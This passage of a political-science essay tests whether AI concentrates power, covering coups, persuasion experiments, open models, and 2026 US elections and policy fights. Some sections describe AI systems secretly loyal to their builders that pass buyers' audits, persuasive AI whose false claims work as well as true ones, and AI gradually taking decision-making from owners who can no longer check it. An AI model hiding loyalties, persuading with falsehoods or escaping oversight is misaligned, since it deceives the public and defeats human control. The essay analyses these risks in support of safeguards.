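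Oil states also differ from one another. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Its experience suggests that strong institutions matter a great deal and might help a country cope with AI income much better than the rentier comparison implies. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes after the oil arrived, so Norway is only a partial test.

The technology may also not go far enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption they share. Drago himself discusses obstacles to automation in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), including tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and never write down. If a firm still needs even a tenth of its staff for work that machines can't do,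 those employees may be able to bargain hard, because a strike would stop everything else. But they would probably be few and well paid, and might not use their leverage for anyone else.

### Force without soldiers

Even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey him. In August 1991, when senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Soldiers often obey such orders, but plotters can never be sure that they will.

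In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how AI could remove this uncertainty and describe three dangers. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him personally. The people who build a system might make it secretly loyal to themselves, and the armed forces and government might come to rely on it without knowing. Or a small group might have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

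Any of these would be an extreme case of conversion. A company executive with a secretly loyal system could turn technical skill into military power without winning an election or persuading a general. Dahl's New Haven had nothing similar, since even a very rich man could not buy the police force.

The report analyses what could happen, and nobody has carried out such a coup. Its scenarios generally require armed forces to give AI systems authority over weapons or vital networks, which would take years and involve many officials who could insist on safeguards. A secret loyalty would also have to go undetected in every test the buyers ran. But a coup needs to succeed only once, so failed or abandoned attempts would offer little reassurance.

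Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI for a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions. Sharing capabilities would deliberately disperse a resource. If a legislature, the courts and the opposition had systems as good as the president's, they would have a better chance of noticing what he was doing, though to stop him they would still need someone with weapons to obey them.

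### What experiments show about persuasion

The evidence on whether money can buy persuasion is much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting about 14 minutes, with either a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. After the conversation, they rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

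| Persuader | Preparation or experience | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
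| AI systems | Instructions to use facts and information | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. All the debaters chose the issues themselves and earned bonuses for doing well, and 43 of them later practised against the AI that had beaten them. Even so, the highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average.

The AI systems seem to have won by giving people more information, faster. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short, slow messages, it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

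These results matter for conversion because skill used to be hard to buy in quantity. A rich campaign could hire a champion debater, but she could talk to only one voter at a time. A campaign can run thousands of copies of an AI system at once. Dahl thought skilled politicians could rise without much wealth, but their skill gives them less of an advantage if anyone with money can rent a more persuasive AI system.

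The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also get people to give money. Participants talked to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7, though the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Giving up part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller commitment than a monthly donation or a vote.

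Most of the persuasion wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again asked participants from the first three experiments for their opinions, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

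A campaign would therefore gain most from AI conversations just before an election, or perhaps from repeating them, which the experiments did not test. People also took part for pay and talked to strangers. When William Celentano ran for mayor of New Haven, many Italian voters knew him or knew somebody who did, and a chatbot might be much less persuasive when competing with a neighbour. No one argued the other side in these conversations either, whereas in a real election the effects of each party's AI might largely cancel out.

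### Who gains when persuasion becomes cheap

The experiments compared AI with humans, not rich campaigns with poor ones, so they can't show whether AI makes influence more cumulative. Hackenburg and colleagues say that rich organizations could gain by using the best systems more widely, but that small charities and activists could gain if persuasion became cheap enough for everybody.

Suppose a city has 100,000 voters, and one campaign has £1 million while its rival has £10,000. If a canvasser's conversation costs £4, the rich campaign can pay for 250,000 conversations and the poor one for 2,500, enough to reach one voter in forty. If an AI conversation costs 10 pence, the poor campaign can afford one with every voter. The rich campaign can afford a hundred with each, but few voters would put up with more than two or three.

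When something becomes cheap enough, having more money than an opponent may stop mattering much. A rich campaign can still buy a hundred times as many conversations as a poor one, but most of them are no longer worth having. This is a real argument for dispersion, and it applies equally to research, translation and legal drafting, where a small group may need only one good document.

The example assumes that both campaigns can use equally good systems and get voters to talk to them. If the best system is expensive, or a social media company charges a lot for access to its users, the rich campaign regains its advantage. Voters' attention would be the scarce resource, and whoever controlled access to it would gain.

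Suppliers could also gain influence even if every campaign had equal access. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for. A supplier could make its model slightly better at defending low taxes than high ones, and the campaigns might not notice. The participants were bad at spotting false claims, so the accuracy of what voters hear would also depend heavily on the people who build and deploy the systems.

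### Slow adoption and wide access

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known general case against expecting AI to concentrate power rapidly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI, like electricity and the internet, to transform society over decades, because new methods have to be turned into useful products and organizations then have to change how they work before they gain much from them. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

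If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, employees, voters and courts will have time to respond before many people lose their economic leverage. They also expect people to stay in control of AI systems and to spend a growing part of their work supervising them. They oppose policies that would restrict advanced AI to a few trusted organizations, because they think this would concentrate power and leave society more vulnerable if one of them failed.

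Rapid improvement in AI models doesn't by itself refute this argument, which is about how quickly organizations adopt what the models can do. Slow average adoption makes a sudden loss of work less likely, but in the meantime it could make influence less dispersed by giving early adopters more power. If hospitals, schools and city councils take twenty years to reorganize while a few technology firms take two, those firms will have a long lead. AI developers are especially well placed to adopt early because they understand their own products and need nobody's permission to use them internally.

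Wide public use of AI is a stronger reason for optimism. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Domhoff recalls that Dahl thought it relatively easy to enter New Haven's "political stratum", the small group of very active citizens, and that this kept politicians alert to what people wanted. AI could make entry easier still. A first-time candidate can use it for help with a budget, a speech or the rules for getting on the ballot, help that once had to come from a party organization or expensive advisers.

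Some developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run. The developer can't cut off access to a downloaded copy or change it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. That delay hardly matters to a tenants' association, but it could be decisive in a cyberattack or an attempted coup.

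What someone can do with an open model also depends on how much computing power they have. A student and a large company that download the same model will get answers of the same quality, but the student may be able to run one copy and the company a hundred thousand. Publishing the model disperses knowledge of how to do something much more than the capacity to do it on a large scale.

### Why competition among developers is not dispersion

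OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken one another since 2024, and other American and Chinese companies are not far behind. No developer has had a lasting monopoly on the best systems. This competition lets customers leave a company that raises its prices or refuses reasonable requests. It also makes it harder for one company to take over a government, because its rivals would have the motive and the technical ability to expose the attempt.

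But competition does not make inequality dispersed, because several companies can compete fiercely and each still have money, expert staff, computing power, public attention and access to officials. The invented town can illustrate this if it has three rich residents instead of one:

| Person | Money | Votes | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rich resident | 32 | 31 | 30 |
| Second rich resident | 31 | 30 | 32 |
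| Third rich resident | 30 | 32 | 31 |
| Everyone else combined | 7 | 7 | 7 |

No resident has a majority of any resource, and a different person leads in each column. Yet inequality is cumulative between the three rich residents and everyone else, because each of the three has far more of all three resources than any ordinary resident. Someone who looked only at who leads each column would think that power was widely dispersed. In Walzer's terms, competition can prevent a monopoly of AI while AI remains a dominant good.

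Competition can still help the other residents, as Dahl argued, when it leads rivals to criticize one another in public. If one developer wants strict safety rules and another opposes them, each has a reason to publicize weaknesses in the other's case. But developers may all agree on keeping taxes on data centres low, or on how much governments should pay for AI services. The public would then hear little disagreement from them on those questions, just as New Haven's voters were unlikely to hear a business leader argue for a higher property tax.

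A better test of dispersion is whether the developers depend on others for resources they can't easily replace. Today they depend on electricity companies, chip manufacturers, local governments that approve data centres, and their own engineers. Voters also have influence over them as long as elected officials can make binding rules for the companies. If AI systems came to design the chips and do the engineers' work, the developers would need fewer of these people, even if they competed with each other as fiercely as ever.

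### If AI systems keep the influence

All of this assumes that some group of people ends up with the influence AI provides. Kulveit and colleagues think much of it might pass to AI systems, even if nobody intended this and the systems never rebelled.

A company could reach this position by small and reasonable steps. It lets an AI system choose its suppliers because the system does it better than the purchasing department. It then lets AI decide on hiring and investment because its competitors have done so and are gaining customers. Soon the AI makes too many decisions too quickly for the directors to check, so they use another AI system to check them. The directors are still rich and can still legally overrule the AI systems, but they no longer know enough to do so sensibly.

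The same could happen to a mayor whose AI advisers draft the laws, estimate the costs and report on the results. A fortune or an office is hardly a political resource if its holder can't use it for his own purposes. If this happened to everyone, the distribution of influence among people would matter less, because they would have little of it.

A coup plotter might bring this about more suddenly. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that a person who seized power with AI would make it very easy for the AI systems to take that power, because he would have to trust them with the coup and couldn't easily use other people to control them. If he replaced the soldiers and officials who could disobey him, he would also lose people who could help him if the systems stopped obeying.

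From the outside, it may be hard to tell whether a company's owners or its AI systems are in charge, because the owners' names stay on the documents either way. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems mainly make and how much money they spend without supervision. It would also help to see what happens when the owners disagree with the system. If they regularly reverse its decisions and the company carries on, they still have control. Owners who never reverse its decisions may be satisfied with its work or may have become unable to manage without it.

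## What the political record of AI's owners shows so far

The people who control AI have so far sought political influence by familiar means, such as giving money to campaigns, advising the president and lobbying lawmakers. Both of Dahl's tests therefore apply to them: whether the same people lead in several political resources, and who prevails when people disagree. The results for the United States in 2025 and 2026 are an illustration rather than a study, since most of the evidence comes from news reports about six prominent people and six decisions.

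### Six people and their resources

Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman lead companies that build AI systems or supply the chips and data centres, as Jensen Huang did until November 2026. Forbes (2026) estimated the fortunes of the 400 richest Americans using share prices from 4 September, and Insider.gr's *Ποιος είναι ο πλουσιότερος άνθρωπος στις ΗΠΑ για το 2026* (2026) repeats the ten largest estimates. Forbes's estimate for Altman appeared in August in Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*.

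The ownership details come from Infobae's *Los 10 más ricos de Estados Unidos en 2026, según Forbes* (2026). The details of public appointments come from FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel* and TechRadar's *Trump names new White House council*. Ellison's link to the media is his son David, who is chief executive of Paramount, according to Sherwood News.

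In April 2026, the polling firm Verasight asked 2,000 adults about several of the executives. It reported the answers in *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk*, *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is*, *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* and *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is*. The figures for Zuckerberg are older and come from the Pew Research Center.

| Person | Wealth | Control of AI | Media or platform | Public post | Favourable / unfavourable |
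|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $908bn | xAI; about 38% of SpaceX | X | Led a federal cost-cutting office until May 2025 | 34% / 47% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | $212bn | Runs Meta | Facebook, Instagram | Presidential adviser | 25% / 67% |
| Larry Ellison | $204bn | Co-founder and technology chief of Oracle | Paramount, through his son | Presidential adviser | no figure |
| Jensen Huang | $199bn | Ran Nvidia until November 2026 | None | Presidential adviser | 18% / 12% |
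| Dario Amodei | $15.5bn | Runs Anthropic | None | None | 12% / 13% |
| Sam Altman | $3.3bn | Runs OpenAI | None | None | 18% / 28% |
| *Sources* | Forbes and Insider.gr, September 2026; Financial Express, August 2026 | Infobae, November 2026; FedScoop, March 2026 | Verasight, April 2026; Pew Research Center, early 2025; Sherwood News, 2026 | TechRadar and FedScoop, March 2026 | Verasight, April 2026; Pew Research Center, early 2025 |

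People picked for their position in AI will control AI and will probably be rich, so the other three columns are more informative. Musk, Zuckerberg and Ellison also have some control over what people read or watch, much as John Day Jackson owned two newspapers as well as real estate in New Haven. Jeff Bezos is an even closer match for Jackson, since he owns The Washington Post as well as 8 per cent of Amazon. Altman and Amodei own no news outlet or social network, but they run chatbots that many people ask about politics.

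Control of AI doesn't always go with a large personal fortune. Altman has too little money for the Forbes list, which started at $4.4 billion, and Musk has about 275 times as much. But Altman can direct OpenAI's money and staff, so his own wealth greatly understates his resources. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and as a director on 12 November, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). He lost control of the company but remained one of the richest people in the country. Zuckerberg is more secure than either of them because, although he owns only about 13 per cent of Meta, his shares carry extra votes that give him a majority.

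### Advisers and officeholders

In March 2026 President Trump appointed Zuckerberg, Ellison and Huang to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The first thirteen members also included Sergey Brin of Google and Michael Dell, so five of the ten richest Americans sat on the council. Altman and Amodei were not among the first thirteen.

The council writes reports and makes recommendations but cannot regulate anything, as TAG24's *Trump taps tech oligarchs for science advisory council* points out. It resembles Mayor Lee's Citizens Action Commission in this respect. But a member may gain something even if the council never overrules the president. R&D World's *A science council without scientists* quotes Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who complained that nearly every member had a direct financial stake in the policies under discussion.

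Musk had more real authority than any of these advisers while he led the Department of Government Efficiency, the office that cut federal staff and spending. He left in May 2025 during a bitter quarrel with the administration. A president appointed all four men and could dismiss them. None of the six people in the table has won an election.

The government's main AI posts have gone to people with different backgrounds. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's chief adviser on AI in 2025. In October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates the government's dealings with AI (Duster 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Wealth and high office go together in this administration: Trump has about $7 billion, and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has $7.3 billion.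 But neither man made his fortune by running an AI company.

### What polls say about AI executives

None of the six has the popularity that the ex-plebes brought to New Haven's elections. Musk's critics outnumbered his admirers by 13 points in Verasight's survey, and YouGov's *People and groups in the news* (2025) found a gap of 18 points the previous November. Huang was the only one with more admirers than critics, but 45 per cent of people did not know who he was, and half did not know who Amodei was.

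The polls disagree about how unpopular Altman and Amodei are. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a survey of 1,566 registered voters less than two weeks after Verasight's, gave Altman a net rating of minus 51 and Amodei minus 33. Verasight's figures work out to about minus 10 and minus 1. Excluding everyone without an opinion would lower Altman's Verasight rating only to about minus 22, so the wording of the question or the choice of respondents must explain much of the remaining gap. Veleonis sells advice on public opinion to companies, so it has some interest in telling them they have a problem. Both surveys still found that each man had more critics than admirers.

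In a CNBC/Generation Lab survey of 1,088 people aged 18 to 34, about 70 per cent did not trust Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman or Huang to act responsibly on AI, and 76 per cent did not trust Amodei. But the answers for Microsoft's chief executive add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that respondents could not answer "don't know". Many may have said they distrusted Amodei because they had never heard of him.

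Musk is unpopular but still has a large following. If 34 per cent of American adults like him, that is about 90 million people, far more than any ordinary citizen has. He is ahead of a bus driver in popularity as well as in money, publicity and contacts, which is cumulative inequality by Dahl's definition, though he is probably less popular than a successful politician. His following is a political resource only if some of those 90 million people will vote the way he asks.

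Public support for the companies has also become more partisan. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. An industry that depends on one party's goodwill has more to lose when that party does badly.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI's owners spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections, partly against one another. Leading the Future, a network of political committees launched in August 2025, wanted light federal regulation. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wanted stricter rules, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

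The table draws on *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit) and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

| Donor or group | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | over $445 million | Republicans lost nearly all the statewide races in Texas, where he spent about $224 million |
| Andreessen and Horowitz | $116 million, mainly for Republicans | Republicans did badly nationally |
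| Public First | over $63 million | 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won |
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $50 million, mainly for Republicans | Republicans did badly nationally |

These amounts overlap because some of the Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman money went to Leading the Future. Musk spent nearly four times as much as the two AI networks combined.

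The best-known contest was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI law. Leading the Future's network spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but the race is weak evidence for the power of money, since the AI group that spent more lost. Bores might also have lost if neither group had spent anything.

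Leading the Future's victory in the primary cost it future donations. Brockman afterward backed out of giving another $25 million, amid strong objections from OpenAI's employees, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. OpenAI still needed its staff in 2026, and their disapproval seems to have kept a large sum out of politics.

Most of Leading the Future's 41 winners ran in safe seats, so the total is less impressive than it sounds. A donor who backs 40 candidates certain to win and eight with an even chance can expect 44 winners even if the money never changes a vote. The network did poorly in the closer races. Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, lost despite more than $4 million from the network and a linked committee. Two Republican House candidates in Montana and North Carolina also lost after it backed them with over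 $500,000 each, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

The networks concentrated on primaries, where few people vote and many candidates are unknown. The two had spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to an analysis by the news site the Intercept, cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). As of just before the election, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. This may have been a sensible use of money, but it also meant avoiding the larger electorate that had turned against the industry.

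Donations to safe candidates could still buy access, and Leading the Future may value a friendly hearing from 41 members of Congress more than a few narrow victories. But politicians who receive such help don't always cooperate. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that its donors opposed.

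In exit polls, two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 per cent, answering another question, called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. HR NEWS mentions other polls in which voters did not rank AI among their most important issues. People may agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it but not think of it unprompted. The president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections anyway, so it would be rash to credit the Democratic victories to AI. Those victories do show that very large sums from AI's owners could not overcome a strong national swing.

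The defeats also used up little of these owners' resources. Musk's $445 million was about 1/2,000 of his fortune, roughly what $100 is to a family with $200,000. With that much slack, in Dahl's sense, he could afford similar losses in many more elections.

### Six decisions about AI

The table lists six decisions from July 2025 to November 2026. Several concern pre-emption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides state laws.

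| Decision | Who initiated | Who opposed | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Republicans in Congress, with support from large technology firms | State officials of both parties, consumer groups, Amodei | Opponents: the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Executive order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Trump | Governors and lawmakers of both parties | Unclear: Trump signed it, but much of it had stalled by May 2026 |
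| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Bores and other state legislators | Andreessen's firm and other technology interests | Supporters, but with a weaker law |
| Further attempts at pre-emption in Congress, from late 2025 | The White House, House Republican leaders and a few Democrats | Most Democrats, unions, consumer groups | Opponents, up to the elections |
| Manhattan primary, June 2026 | Bores, with Public First | Leading the Future | Leading the Future |
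| Local limits on data centres, 2026 | Residents and city politicians | Data-centre developers | Residents, in 43 cities |

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) cites the Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation. That margin makes the industry look weaker than it was. A vote a few days earlier would have been much closer, but support for the ban then collapsed, and even Ted Cruz, the senator who had led the effort for it, voted to remove it.

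After failing to attach pre-emption to another unrelated bill, the White House and its allies hoped in March 2026 to add it to a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a compromise. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, though not how people use it. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and admit independent auditors every six months. The maximum penalty would have been $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections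 for Three Years* (2026) reports.

In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order, which did not need a vote, directing federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding some federal grants from states that had them. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By May 2026 the Justice Department had set up a task force to bring cases, but the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. States kept passing laws in the meantime.

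In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after negotiating changes that cut the penalties and brought the law closer to one California already had. A count of successful initiatives would include the act as a win for its sponsor, Alex Bores, but leave out most of what the industry gained from the weaker terms.

Companies that wanted fewer rules lost three of the six contests, clearly won one and had mixed results in two, which is a poor record for a supposed ruling group. The AI companies were also divided. Amodei argued publicly against the ten-year ban, and his company paid for much of the campaign for Bores. OpenAI expressed support for New York's law after Hochul changed it, although Brockman was helping to fund the network that later attacked the law's author. Dahl would have recognized this as competition among leaders, and it gave voters in Manhattan two well-funded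 accounts of the same law.

The disagreement between the two networks had limits, since both promoted AI and relied largely on technology money, and neither campaigned to slow the construction of data centres. Opposition to data centres came mainly from residents, who had little money but had votes in the places where companies wanted to build. Of the six decisions, this one is most like the Hill's campaign against metal houses in 1953. The figure of 43 cities leaves out those that welcomed data centres or never debated them, so we can't use it to estimate how often residents prevail.

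### Winning without a public contest

The difficulty of passing federal laws helps explain both the industry's defeats and one of its larger successes. Companies that want to override state laws need Congress to act, and their opponents can usually prevent that. The same difficulty helps companies avoid strict federal rules. By the elections, Congress had neither pre-empted state laws nor required the binding safety audits in the June draft. Leading the Future's own spokesman said that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

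The administration's National AI Policy Framework, a four-page document of March 2026, also favoured developers. In it, the administration preferred existing agencies to a new AI regulator and took the view that training AI on copyrighted work is legal. The framework has no legal force, and the courts may disagree about copyright. But companies that wanted no new regulator could keep the status quo without winning a vote.

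This outcome alone doesn't show whose influence produced it. Trump may have favoured light rules because AI companies lobbied him, because he feared falling behind China, or because he thought investment and share prices depended on it, as Lindblom would expect. The companies may also have been lucky to have a president who already agreed with them. Early drafts of the framework would be better evidence of who shaped it.

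Nvidia may have exercised a quieter kind of influence. According to Observer, The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department halted an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and transferred it to the Justice Department after Nvidia representatives contacted Commerce officials. Megaspeed had reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips since June 2024. The order of events doesn't prove that Nvidia caused the transfer, and the Justice Department might pursue the case more vigorously. But if the contact did matter, a list of votes and elections would not include it.

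The result therefore depends heavily on which cases are counted. The table treats the later attempts at pre-emption in Congress as one decision. Counting the second unrelated bill, the child-safety package and the June draft separately would raise the companies' defeats from three of six to five of eight, with no change in their influence. Adding the absence of a federal regulator and the administration's position on copyright as cases would improve their record. News reports also over-represent open conflicts, which arise when companies have already failed to settle a matter privately.

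A fairer test would start with a complete list, such as every AI bill that New York's legislators introduced in one year, including those that died in committee. A researcher could record what each company asked for and compare it with what happened. This would still miss ideas that nobody put into a bill, but the result would not depend only on the best-publicized fights.
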